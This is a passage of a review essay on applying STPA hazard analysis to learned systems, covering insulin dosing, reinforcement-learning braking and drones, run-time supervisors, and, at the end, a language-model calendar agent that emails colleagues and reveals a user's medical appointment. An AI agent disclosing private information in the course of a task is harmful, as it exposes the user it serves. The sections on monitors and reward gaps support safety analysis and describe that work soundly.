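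Their treatment of model development is less convincing. They drew each stage of the development lifecycle as a controlled process, with the development team as its controller. They found that asking whether a decision came too early or too late "was not useful", and replaced the question about duration with one about quantity, such as whether the team had selected too many features or too few. But the earlier analysis of image generators found that late filtering requirements could contribute to every hazard in the training data. The findings probably differ because of the diagrams, since no team has to wait for another when a single development team makes every decision. The question about quantity adds little, because the STPA Handbook already treats a command of the wrong size as one form of the "provided" type.

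The team identified seven control loops, and the study reports 13 unsafe control actions from two of them. Each is a cell in a table, and most cells contain only the numbers of the hazards that could follow. The cell for defining the model's objective lists every hazard except a leaked score. A developer cannot tell from this when a choice of objective is dangerous, which the context in an unsafe control action should make clear. The table also treats development choices separately, whereas Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* that harm often emerges from interactions among them. The 2022 study took two weeks and is best read as a trial of the method.

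### An insulin system with no doctor in the loop

In the insulin system, a learned policy uses glucose sensor readings to set the size and time of each dose, and a pump delivers it without human review. Automated insulin systems, called artificial pancreases, already existed, but according to Rismani and colleagues they did not yet use machine learning. The researchers hoped that reinforcement learning could tailor doses to the individual. Clinical trials often leave out people with other illnesses and people from minority groups, so the standard dose best suits patients who resemble the trial participants.

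In the dosing loop, the device can give more or less insulin than the patient needs at that moment, and either hazard can kill. Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions, such as the policy setting too large a dose or setting the right dose too late. They also count inaccurate readings from the glucose sensor as unsafe control actions, although a reading is feedback under the rule they apply to the sepsis alarm.

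They give seven loss scenarios for the loop, and five would be familiar to an engineer who had never worked with machine learning. The sensor may break, give wrong readings or take them at the wrong rate; the pump, valves or tubes may be damaged; or the pump's own controller may not be tuned to the policy's commands. An engineer can write a test for each of these. The other two are a badly designed reward and "improper design and training" of the algorithm, and the latter covers almost anything that could be wrong with the policy.

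The analysis of the design stage is more useful here. The developer might choose a reward that favours quick drops in glucose over long-term health, leave an important physiological measurement out of the policy's inputs, train the policy on too narrow a range of simulated patients, or evaluate it too early. Rismani and colleagues thus explain a bad dose by looking for a bad decision in development. This gives the developer something to fix, but it does not explain why a policy with a sensible reward and varied training would still choose a dangerous dose for one patient.

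The choice of boundary also determined whether the analysts found any unfairness. In the dosing loop, they identified no unsafe control actions directly related to social or ethical risks. They found the danger to underrepresented patients only at the design stage, where a narrow training environment could produce a policy that doses badly the people whom personalised dosing was supposed to help.

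Rismani and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in STPA's terms by treating the agent's map of its environment as the process model and its reward model as the control algorithm. The second match is misleading because the policy chooses the dose while the device is running. The reward shaped the policy during training, and affects later doses only if the system keeps learning. An analyst who inspects the reward has checked what the developers asked for, but still has to find out what the policy learned. Many reinforcement learning agents also have no separate map of their environment to inspect.

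The list of losses includes autonomy, yet in the diagram the patient controls nothing in the dosing loop and cannot send information directly to the policy or the pump. If the patient feels shaky from low blood sugar or is about to go for a run, that information can reach the device only through the glucose sensor. A designer could respond by adding a button that pauses the pump, and would then have to analyse when pressing it is unsafe.

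The wider analysis of patient care again includes people as controllers. A doctor may prescribe the device to someone it does not suit, or withhold it from someone it would help. A caregiver may misread an alert and fail to step in. These mistakes can happen even when the policy has no fault, and testing the policy in simulation would not reveal them.

### Malfunctions, bad decisions and failed coordination

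Rismani and colleagues sort the unsafe control actions in all three cases into three kinds. The most common is a malfunction, as when the insulin pump cannot release the required dose. Another comes from a poor design decision or misuse, such as the data team's choice of variables that reveal a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The third is a failure of coordination or communication. In their example, the image generator's developers might receive the wrong safety requirements or have too little time to meet them before launch.

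This sorting helps decide who should respond, such as an engineer for a broken pump or a manager for a missed handover. But it groups unsafe control actions by cause, and in STPA causes belong to step four. If a policy orders the correct dose and the pump fails to deliver it, the STPA Handbook would treat this as a loss scenario in which a safe command does not take effect. Analysts who record it as an unsafe control action called "malfunction" may stop there and never ask why nothing in the system detected the undelivered dose.

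The categories also show how much the kind of system affects the results. Most unsafe control actions in the medical cases led to physical harm or poor performance. Rismani and colleagues had a clear idea of what a wrong dose or a missed infection looks like, but not of what makes an image insufficiently creative.

### The PHASE guideline

Rismani and colleagues wrote PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people who build AI products and have no training in system safety. It keeps the four steps of STPA and adds examples from machine learning and advice on how much to write. A team should normally list four to six losses and never more than ten, then find two to six hazards. Its first control diagram should have only three or four controllers and controlled processes, and each unsafe control action should lead to roughly two to five loss scenarios.

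These limits make a first attempt manageable, though they can force early decisions about what to leave out. Jatho and colleagues, for example, would have had to cut their list of 30 losses at the start. PHASE refers teams to existing lists of algorithmic harms when they identify losses, because engineers used to thinking about injury may overlook humiliation or unequal treatment. It also warns that a model's behaviour can change and that new capabilities may amount to new control actions, so the team should update the analysis when the control structure changes.

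The guideline's worked example is less detailed than the STPA Handbook requires. It concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and one of its unsafe control actions is that a judge enters incorrect information. The context column records only that the judge is entering the required data, which does not help identify when a mistake would matter. PHASE also excludes writing safety requirements from its scope, although requirements are the part of an STPA that engineers can build and test.

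Rismani and colleagues claim four benefits for PHASE. The best supported is that it examines the whole system. An audit of the sepsis model's accuracy could find nothing wrong even if a doctor who trusts the alarm too much misdiagnoses an infant. They also say PHASE brings social factors into the analysis. It did so at the design stage of the insulin system but not in the dosing loop, so this benefit depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. In a later version of the paper, they accept that the guideline cannot make an analyst consider every harm, and claim only that an explicit list makes omissions easier to challenge.

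Another claimed benefit is a chain of accountability. When the alarm contributes to a misdiagnosis, an analyst can trace the error to the data team, the model's training, the doctor's understanding of the alert, or a combination of these. This is plausible, but the demonstration used imagined errors. Tracing a real one would require records of who decided what, which a control diagram does not contain.

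Finally, they say that PHASE helps a team follow hazards that emerge over time, for instance when an insulin policy adapts to a patient. The medical cases do not test this claim, because the insulin analysis did not cover the practical conditions of running the device, doctors were not yet using the sepsis alarm, and the paper reports no follow-up on either system after it had changed.

The lead author carried out the analyses in all three cases, with comments from co-authors and help from experts on each system. They tried the guideline out with students on a graduate course and at workshops, then revised it, but they don't report how many hazards the students found or whether different students found the same ones. The later version of the paper recommends that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists, which would show how much the results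 of a PHASE analysis depend on who does it.

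## An emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning: from data to network layers

Rismani and colleagues explained a bad insulin dose by looking for a bad decision in development. Few earlier analysts could have done so, because most had left development out of their models. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed attempts to use STPA on systems with learned components. They kept 31 of an initial 144 papers, and their table marks only two of those as modelling development as well as operation.

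An analyst who diagrams only the system in operation can trace a hazard back only as far as the trained model. For example, a car may brake too late for pedestrians at dusk even though the camera, the wiring and the brakes all work. Nearly all the training images may have shown daylight, but the diagram leaves out the people who chose them.

Qi and colleagues proposed an extended method, DeepSTPA, to fill this gap. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake controlled by a reinforcement learning policy.

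### Loops around the network and inside it

DeepSTPA's first extension is to draw control loops for every stage of the development lifecycle and link them. The people who collect data control what goes into the dataset, the training process adjusts the model, and developers use test results to decide whether to change the data or the model. Each stage works on what the previous stage produced, so an omission in the data can pass through training and testing into the deployed car. The links should also carry feedback to earlier stages, so that the people who choose the training data find out if a car nearly hits someone at dusk.

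This resembles the diagrams of company teams in the study of image generators, but DeepSTPA also diagrams the inside of the model. A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights set in training, and passes on a new list. DeepSTPA assigns functions to the layers and draws control loops among them, so that an analyst can trace a fault to part of the network.

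Qi and colleagues list five unsafe control actions for the brake. The first is an incomplete reward function, the fourth concerns the settings of an image-processing layer, and the fifth is an overestimated action value, which is too favorable a prediction of how a braking decision will turn out. None of these is a command to the brakes, so each needs an explanation of how it could lead to a wrong command.

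### How the brake learned

The agent they modelled comes from *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017). It drives a simulated car along a straight road towards a pedestrian, who either crosses or stays on the pavement. Every tenth of a second, it chooses no, weak, medium or strong braking.

The agent's network receives 15 numbers, which are the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position in two directions at each of the last five time steps. It has five hidden layers and outputs four action values, one for each action the agent can choose. An action value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

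The reward has to discourage both collisions and needless stops. With the constants that Chae and colleagues used, the reward at each step is:

−(0.001 × *d*² + 0.1) × *s* − (0.01 × *v*² + 100, if there is a collision)

Here *d* is the distance to the pedestrian in metres, *s* is the speed lost during the step, and *v* is the car's speed, both in metres per second. The first part penalises braking, more heavily when the pedestrian is far away. The penalty for one step of the hardest braking is about 1.7 at 40 metres and 0.12 at 5 metres. The second part penalises collisions, slightly more at higher speeds. The simulator counts a collision whenever the car comes within three metres of a crossing pedestrian.

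Collisions were rare in training, so the agent had few examples to learn from. Chae and colleagues therefore stored these examples in a separate "trauma memory" and included ten steps from it in every round of learning. The agent's total reward settled at a high level after about 2,000 episodes with this memory, but the policy kept fluctuating without it.

Chae and colleagues then ran 10,000 trials at each of 16 time-to-collision values, the time the car would take to reach the pedestrian at its initial speed. The agent had no collisions when it had at least 1.5 seconds, the shortest time in its training. At 0.9 seconds, it collided in 61% of trials. They attributed the collisions to cars going too fast to stop even with full braking.

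### From the road back to the reward function

Chae and colleagues explain that without the speed term in the collision penalty, an agent that could not avoid an accident would not slow down, because the penalty for hitting someone at 60 km/h would be no larger than at 20 km/h. A developer who left the term out would have written an incomplete reward function, which is the first item on Qi and colleagues' list.

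The published function has a smaller gap of the same kind. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 3.5 metres ahead. The hardest braking would stop it in about 0.9 metres, so it will cross the three-metre line whatever the agent does, and the simulator will count a collision. Slowing by one metre per second before the line would reduce the collision penalty by about 0.07, but braking would add a penalty of about 0.11. The agent therefore gets a higher reward by not braking, although a car that braked hard would stop well short of the pedestrian. The same is true at any speed below 18 km/h once the car can no longer avoid crossing the line, and training speeds started at 10 km/h.

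The trained network may still brake, since a policy does not follow its reward exactly, but the case shows how an analyst could work backwards from an injury. The unsafe control action on the road is that the policy provides no brake command when a pedestrian steps out a few metres ahead of a slow car. In step four, the analyst finds that the policy gives "no braking" the highest value because it earned more reward in training. An ordinary STPA of the operating car would probably stop at this finding.

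The analyst can then use the lifecycle diagram to examine the developer, whose choice of constants is also a control action. That choice is unsafe when the penalty for braking exceeds the benefit of a slower impact. The analyst can also ask what feedback could have revealed the mistake. In their main results, Chae and colleagues report the share of trials that ended in a collision, which is the same whether the car hits the pedestrian at 15 km/h or 5 km/h.

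An analyst could derive two requirements from this. First, at every speed in the training range, slowing down before an unavoidable collision must earn more reward than not slowing down. Second, the test results must include the speed of impact. An engineer can check the first requirement with a few lines of arithmetic before training starts.

### A number that is too high

The overestimated action value comes from a well-known weakness in the way such agents learn. During training, the program compares the network's value for an action with a target, which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation:

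target = *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*Q* is the network's estimate, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ ranges over the four braking choices, and *γ* is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Taking the maximum of uncertain estimates tends to make the target too high. If all four choices are really worth 50 and the network estimates them at 48, 49, 51 and 52, the estimates are right on average, but the target uses 52. The program then adjusts the earlier action's value towards a figure that is too high, and the error spreads back through the situations that led there.

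*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) demonstrated this in Atari-playing agents of the same type, eight years before DeepSTPA. It also introduced a remedy, Double DQN, in which one copy of the network picks the best next action and another estimates its value. The second copy is an older version of the first, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. In *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Nagarajan, White and Machado trained two separate value estimates instead. This reduced the overestimation further and scored higher than Double DQN in 47 of 57 games.

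Neither remedy is among the four safety requirements that Qi and colleagues derive for this unsafe control action. Two of the requirements cover the design of the reward and the replay memory, a store of past experience from which the agent learns. Chae and colleagues' agent already had a replay memory and a reward with carefully weighted terms, but its training target still took the maximum, so a team could satisfy both requirements without removing the cause of the overestimation.

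The item is also hard to fit into STPA. An action value is an estimate that the controller uses to choose a command, so the STPA Handbook's rules would put an error in it among the causes in step four. An overestimate is also not dangerous if all four values are too high by the same amount, because the agent's choice stays the same. The hazard arises when the value of "no braking" is overestimated by more than that of "strong braking" while someone is in the road, and an analyst would have to state that context.

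### Can a layer be a controller?

Layer-level analysis is the more doubtful of DeepSTPA's two extensions. When the brake is in operation, a layer has hardly any of the features the *STPA Handbook* attributes to a controller, such as a process model, feedback and authority over whatever is below it in the diagram. It computes its output from its input by a fixed rule and receives no feedback from the next layer. During training, corrections pass backwards through the network, but they come from the training algorithm, which adjusts all the layers together. The numbers passing between layers fit better in the handbook's separate category for inputs and outputs that are neither control nor feedback.

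The handbook encourages analysts to start with a broad diagram and zoom in. Its example goes from an aircraft to the wheel brakes to the brake control unit. At each of these levels, engineers can say what the part is responsible for, and the diagram shows functions, which need not match the physical parts. The developers of the braking network chose to give its third hidden layer 50 units, but nobody assigned that layer a responsibility, and whatever the network has learned about pedestrians may be spread over several layers.

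The fourth item on Qi and colleagues' list, which concerns the kernel size and stride of a convolutional layer, shows the difficulty. Convolutional layers are commonly used on images and slide a small filter across the picture. The kernel size is the width of the filter, and the stride is how far it moves each time. If these are badly chosen, the network could lose small details, such as a distant pedestrian. But an engineer fixes both numbers before training, so the controller is the engineer rather than the layer, and the lifecycle diagram already has a place for that decision.

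The published agent doesn't have a convolutional layer either. Chae and colleagues fed it the pedestrian's position directly and used only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The item could apply to a version of the brake that works from camera images, but it doesn't apply to the 2017 design.

Engineers also had lists of such faults before DeepSTPA. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) drew on 1,059 documents from developers' websites and interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. Its categories include unsuitable layer properties, badly chosen loss functions (the measures that training tries to reduce) and poor training data. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) includes "wrong filter size in a convolutional layer" among its standard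 fault types.

Humbatova and colleagues tested four tools that try to locate the fault in a badly performing network. When they counted only the one known repair for each network as correct, the highest average recall (the share of faults found) was 0.31, and the highest average precision (the share of reports that were correct) was 0.23. When they also accepted other repairs that worked at least as well, the best tool reached a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.41. So a faulty network often has several equally good repairs in different places. This is a problem for layer-level STPA, because an analyst may trace a missed pedestrian to the filter size when a different activation function or learning rate would also have prevented it.

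Debugging tools also exist for reinforcement learning. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, describe one that needs no control diagram. It monitors training for symptoms such as wrongly calculated targets, too little exploration or an agent that keeps repeating one action. They report that it diagnosed real faults in 83% of cases when tested on 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow. In a trial with 15 practitioners, participants found 3.6 times as many faults with the tool as they did by hand.

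A debugger of this kind checks for training that has gone wrong. It would probably miss the gap in the braking reward, because training on that reward can run smoothly and produce exactly the behaviour the reward favours. To find the gap, someone has to start from an injured pedestrian and check what the reward is in that case. STPA provides that starting point, and the lifecycle loops lead from there to the person who set the constants. The layer diagram adds a reminder to check the architecture, but a list of common faults would do the same with less work.

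### The comparison with ordinary STPA

Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on the brake. They took their baseline and the attributes for comparison from *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022), which assessed those four hazard analysis methods on an automatic emergency brake. On attributes where they see an improvement, they rate STPA as working "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively". They acknowledge that DeepSTPA requires more resources.

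These ratings are the judgement of the people who designed the method. They do not include the number of hazards each method found or the hours each took, and an analyst outside the team might not agree with them. DeepSTPA's diagram covers more, so it will almost certainly produce a longer list, but that list can include items that do not apply to the system, such as the filter size. A fairer test would be to have a separate team apply each method to the same brake, then count the faults that engineers later confirmed.

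The comparison also understates what ordinary STPA can cover. An analyst can put data collection and training inside the system boundary without changing any of the four steps, as Rismani and colleagues did. DeepSTPA's lifecycle diagram is still a useful template, because 29 of the 31 surveyed papers left out development.

### From layers to driving modules

The main later development of the idea is *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which cites the 2023 survey and extends STPA in the same two directions, for a car that steers, accelerates and brakes itself on motorways. The method, also called UniSTPA, covers five stages: designing scenarios, preparing data, training, verification and deployment. Inside the driving model, Kou and colleagues analyse modules rather than single layers: one for perception, one for navigation, and one for prediction and planning.

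A module is a better candidate for a controller than a layer is. Engineers train the three modules together, but each has a stated job and an explicit interface with the others. An analyst can ask what happens if the prediction module predicts another car's lane change too late, and can look for the error at the interface.

Kou and colleagues list 14 representative unsafe control actions. One is training a perception module that does not detect small objects on the road well enough. They give three possible causes: too few examples in the data, poor labelling of small objects, and a network architecture that cannot pick out their features. Treating the architecture as a cause, in step four, fits STPA better than treating the filter size as an unsafe control action, as DeepSTPA does. The resulting requirements are a dedicated dataset with labelling standards and a network that processes the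 scene at several scales.

In another entry, the team may optimise the model too strongly for efficient high-speed cruising, at the expense of safe merging at ramps. As with the braking reward, the fault is in the objective the developers set, so more training would only make the car better at pursuing that objective.

Kou and colleagues also work out how feedback from the road could reach developers. Monitors in the car check its motion, perception and planned path. If the path monitor finds a problem, the car can respond at once, for instance by asking the driver to take over, and the verification team can add the situation to its test scenarios. They describe this mechanism but do not test it in a car or a simulator. Some of the requirements would also create new work. For example, using a reinforcement learning algorithm to assess the risk of each path, as one requires, would add another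 learned component to analyse.

The evidence that UniSTPA works better is the same type as DeepSTPA's. Kou and colleagues rate UniSTPA "strong" on learning-based systems and ordinary STPA "moderate", but they give no measured comparison. They also rate the cost of both methods as "high", though it is hard to believe the costs are similar when UniSTPA repeats the analysis over five stages. They name reducing UniSTPA's cost as future work.

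Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL-STPA* that learned systems of this type "cannot be decomposed into control elements", and instead look for unsafe actions by testing what the trained policy does.

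## A delivery drone: finding unsafe actions by testing a trained policy

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried RL-STPA on a simulated delivery drone that has to fly to a target, avoid obstacles on the way and land. On a conventional drone, engineers might write a separate program for each of these jobs, and an analyst could draw each program as a controller with its own commands. Here a single neural network does all three jobs by turning sensor readings into flight commands, and no engineer designed any part of it specifically to avoid trees.

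In an earlier set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that ordinary STPA is not sufficient for reinforcement learning. With DeepSTPA, Qi and colleagues look for controllers among the network's layers, whereas RL-STPA divides up the flight.

### Mission phases as control actions

The analyst splits the mission into subtasks, guided by the order of events and by people who know the job. Senczyszyn and colleagues chose three for the drone and report results for the second, obstacle avoidance. They treat the subtask itself as a control action and apply STPA's four types to it:

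| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The policy does not avoid an obstacle the drone is approaching |
| Provided | The policy takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The policy starts avoiding the obstacle too late to do so safely |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The policy does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough to keep a safe distance |

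Every unsafe action except the needless swerve can be traced to the same hazard, in which the drone comes closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation of 0.25 metres. A drone that passes 10 centimetres from a trunk without hitting it is still in a hazardous state, because a gust could cause a collision.

Dividing the flight into subtasks and testing each one separately lets a developer test every phase sufficiently. A developer who scores only whole missions may have few examples of the difficult part.

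The example fits STPA only loosely, though. The policy sends flight commands continuously and has no separate "avoid" command, so the analyst decides which stretch of flight counts as avoidance. If the drone clips a tree, the analyst may be unable to tell whether it turned too late or too weakly. The last entry in the table also describes strength rather than duration, so under the STPA Handbook's rules it belongs with "provided". Senczyszyn and colleagues later use this entry for flights in which the drone reacted too strongly as well as too weakly. An engineer who read only the entry would make the drone swerve harder, which could make some of those flights worse.

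### Flying in wind

Nobody can read the causes of an unsafe action from the network's parameters, so Senczyszyn and colleagues look for loss scenarios through what they call perturbation testing. They change the conditions in the simulator, fly the policy repeatedly, and study the paths it takes. Their slides also propose adding noise to sensors and commands, delaying inputs, and hiding part of the surroundings, but the published results cover only wind and the arrangement of obstacles.

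They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The program gathered 2,048 steps of experience at a time and trained on each set ten times in batches of 256. This initial training did not prepare the drone for wind.

In each test flight, the drone started a fixed distance from the obstacle and had to reach a point the same distance beyond it.

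| Obstacle | Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

A wind of 9 metres per second is about 32 km/h, which a delivery company would meet on many ordinary days.

The most interesting result is in the first row, where, with one tree and no wind, the drone reached its target on every flight but still broke the 0.25-metre rule. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen no problem with this policy. Senczyszyn and colleagues noticed the problem because they had defined a hazard separately from a failed flight, as STPA's first step requires, and measured the drone's distance from the tree.

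However, their slides from September 2025 report that the drone kept its minimum separation in the baseline condition. The 2026 paper reports that it did not, and does not explain the change. The earlier tests may have used a different policy or threshold.

The paper also gives no figure for how often or how badly the drone broke the rule, although it defines a score that could have provided one:

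penalty = −5 × (*d*<sub>min</sub> − *d*) / *d*<sub>min</sub>

Here *d*<sub>min</sub> is the minimum separation and *d* is the distance the drone's laser sensor measures. The penalty is zero at 0.25 metres, −2.5 at half that distance, and −5 at contact. Average penalties for each wind speed would have shown whether the drone came a centimetre too close to the leaves or touched them.

### What 20 flights can show

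Senczyszyn and colleagues flew the calm single-tree course 20 times, and the other percentages are consistent with 20 flights each. Twenty flights can reveal a large problem but can't rule out a moderate one. If the drone fails on a fraction *p* of calm flights, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>, which is still about 5% when *p* is 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 flights without a failure.

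The drop from 19 successes at 4.5 metres per second to 11 at 9 metres per second is unlikely to be due to chance. If both winds were equally difficult, a gap that wide would appear less than 1% of the time. The evidence for the other differences is weaker. The drop from 55% to 40% represents only three more failures. The drone failed twice with three trees, but if the extra trees had made no difference, both failures would still have occurred in that set of flights about one time in four.

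Senczyszyn and colleagues retrained the policy for 3 million time steps at each wind level, so a few hundred extra test flights would have added little computation.

### An operating limit and a second round of training

From these results, Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy when obstacles resemble those in training and the wind is no stronger than 4.5 metres per second, but their evidence doesn't support this. One of the 20 flights at that wind speed failed, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%. By their own definition of the hazard, the policy was also unsafe in still air.

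The limit also needs someone to enforce it. An ordinary control structure would include the dispatcher who decides whether the drone takes off, and the analyst would ask where the dispatcher's wind readings come from and what happens if the wind rises halfway through a delivery. A list of mission phases leaves out these questions. A dispatcher relying on an old forecast could send the drone out in conditions beyond the limits established by the tests.

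Perturbation testing found the conditions in which the policy fails, but a loss scenario also needs a cause. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can identify correlations between conditions and failures but have limited understanding of what causes the network's decisions. They looked for a cause in how the policy was developed, as the earlier analyses of insulin dosing and braking did. They decided that the training had included too little disturbance and that the reward had not sufficiently discouraged flying close to obstacles, so they added training stages with increasing wind and penalized getting too close.

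Retraining the drone in wind can test this explanation, because practice should reduce the failures if lack of practice caused them. The 2026 paper leaves the results for future work, but in their slides, Senczyszyn and colleagues report that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%, which supports the explanation. They do not say how many flights these rates are based on or whether the retrained drone kept its distance from the tree. The calm flights had already shown that the success rate can be high even when the drone flies too close to the tree.

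Retraining also produces a different policy, so the team has to repeat all the tests, including those the old policy passed. For this reason, RL-STPA repeats the analysis until the policy meets the safety requirements. Even then, the tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to simulate, and a real drone may behave differently from a simulated one.

### Supervising a policy nobody can explain

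Other engineers accept that they cannot explain the policy, so they put a supervisor between it and the machine to limit what its commands can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for this design on the grounds that a learned controller should keep its authority only while a monitor can justify it, and that a simple, verified controller should otherwise take over. The fallback only has to keep the system safe, even if it does the job poorly.

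There is also a regulatory motive. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) states that neural network controllers are difficult or impossible to certify under the United States military's airworthiness criteria.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, used STPA to find requirements for such a supervisor before anyone built it. They planned a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The supervisor, which they call run-time assurance, would receive each command from the network and choose the closest command that keeps the aircraft apart and inside the test range:

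minimise ‖*u*<sub>network</sub> − *u*‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0

In this formula, *u* is the command that reaches the aircraft and *h* is a safety margin, such as the distance left before the two aircraft are too close. The function *α* is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin grows. If *α*(*h*) were 0.5*h*, for example, the wingman could close at up to 50 metres per second with 100 metres of margin and 5 metres per second with 10 metres, but could not move closer with no margin left. A command that meets the condition passes through unchanged. The margin must also account for the aircraft's physical limits, because a wingman at a permitted distance may already be closing too fast to stop.

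Hobbs and colleagues kept the full control structure and drew the network as a single controller inside it. They explain in one line that the network might give a dangerous command because its training did not consider safety constraints. They derive five requirements for the network's output and 16 for the supervisor's. The larger number for the supervisor makes sense because the flight's safety now depends more on it, and engineers can work out how ordinary software will fail. The supervisor might send a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots, or need more time for a calculation than it has. A crew member might switch the supervisor off and then on again when the aircraft are already too close.

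It could also receive a wrong position for the lead aircraft. The network would receive the same wrong position, so both could fail together. As further safeguards, Have Leash has a monitor that returns control to the pilot when the aircraft exceeds set limits on its motion, and a safety pilot in the wingman who can look out of the window. A delivery drone has no pilot on board. If its supervisor relied on the same laser sensor as its policy, neither would detect a branch that the sensor missed.

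Have Leash was only a plan, but a related supervisor has since flown. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of one on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that Hobbs and colleagues had considered for their test. The supervisor blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. The pilot in these tests was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a supervisor correcting a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation.

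Supervisors of this type calculate the safe region from a model of how the aircraft moves. For the delivery drone, that model would have to include wind, which the policy's training left out. Otherwise, the supervisor could let the drone fly too close to a tree to turn away in a gust.

Analysts have also used STPA on a real aircraft. In July 2023, the US Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of agents trained by reinforcement learning. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the analysis that preceded the flight. The analysts assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the aircraft's other safeguards could handle it.

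The team found gaps in the safeguards. Onboard software kept each command between a minimum and a maximum, but did not block dangerous combinations of permitted commands or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. Another safeguard switched the agent off at set speed and altitude limits. The team could not easily change those limits, so it could test the safeguard only by flying the aircraft up to them. The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the agent was not in control.

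All of these findings came from the control structure that RL-STPA leaves out, and none required looking inside the network. An analyst can therefore use ordinary STPA on a system with a learned policy by drawing the policy as one box. Bowers and Thomas do not explain why the agent would send oscillating commands, but the team could still prepare for them. The aircraft's design was already fixed, so some of the remedies had to be changes to test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the analysis during design.

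Amazon Robotics has proposed a supervisor for warehouse robots that move among people at up to 2 metres per second. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) starts with a robot that can only continue or make an emergency stop, and lists nine unsafe control actions, such as sending no stop command when a person is within braking distance. In one scenario, the perception network fails to recognise workers in yellow vests because its training data did not prepare it for them. In another, a fleet designed for 20 robots grows to 50, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no part has failed. A robot at full speed travels 36 centimetres in 180 milliseconds.

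Negri derives eight safety requirements from the analysis and adds a supervisor with three parts. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, delays and failing sensors, a predictor estimates what will happen next, and a decision engine can slow the robot before a stop becomes necessary. Negri counts all eight requirements as satisfied, but only on the basis of the design, as Amazon had not yet scheduled the first trial, with 10 robots. Negri also says the existing robot already meets two of the requirements: issuing a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person within braking distance, and detecting 98% of hazards. But the scenarios in the same slides include the 180-millisecond delay and a change of lighting that cuts the perception network's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7%.

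The warehouse supervisor's task is harder than that of the supervisor in Have Leash, which receives the other aircraft's position by radio. People in a warehouse don't transmit their positions, so the robot depends on its perception network to find them. If the network classifies a worker as a shelf with high confidence, the supervisor can help only if its monitor detects that the input is unfamiliar. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck for such systems. It proposes letting the monitor use the learned component's output, which designers usually forbid, and derives conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds.

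## Language-model agents that use software tools

A language-model agent acts on a calendar, a database or an email account by calling tools, so supervisory software can inspect each call before the tool runs. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use STPA to decide what that software should forbid.

### A calendar agent and a medical appointment

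One example is an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It has three tools: `list_events` returns every event with its details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment.

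Nobody attacked the system, and all three tools worked. The user approved the change, but the agent had asked only about the new time, not the wording of the email.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA's steps without drawing a control structure, but their description contains the parts of one. The user directs the agent by editing the calendar and answering the agent's questions. The agent directs the calendar and the email service through tool calls and receives the results as feedback. Doshi and colleagues suggest that an agent could negotiate new times by email, but theirs has no tool for reading replies, a gap that a diagram would have exposed. If Bob writes back that he can't come at 3 p.m., the agent won't receive his answer.

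### From a loss to an enforced rule

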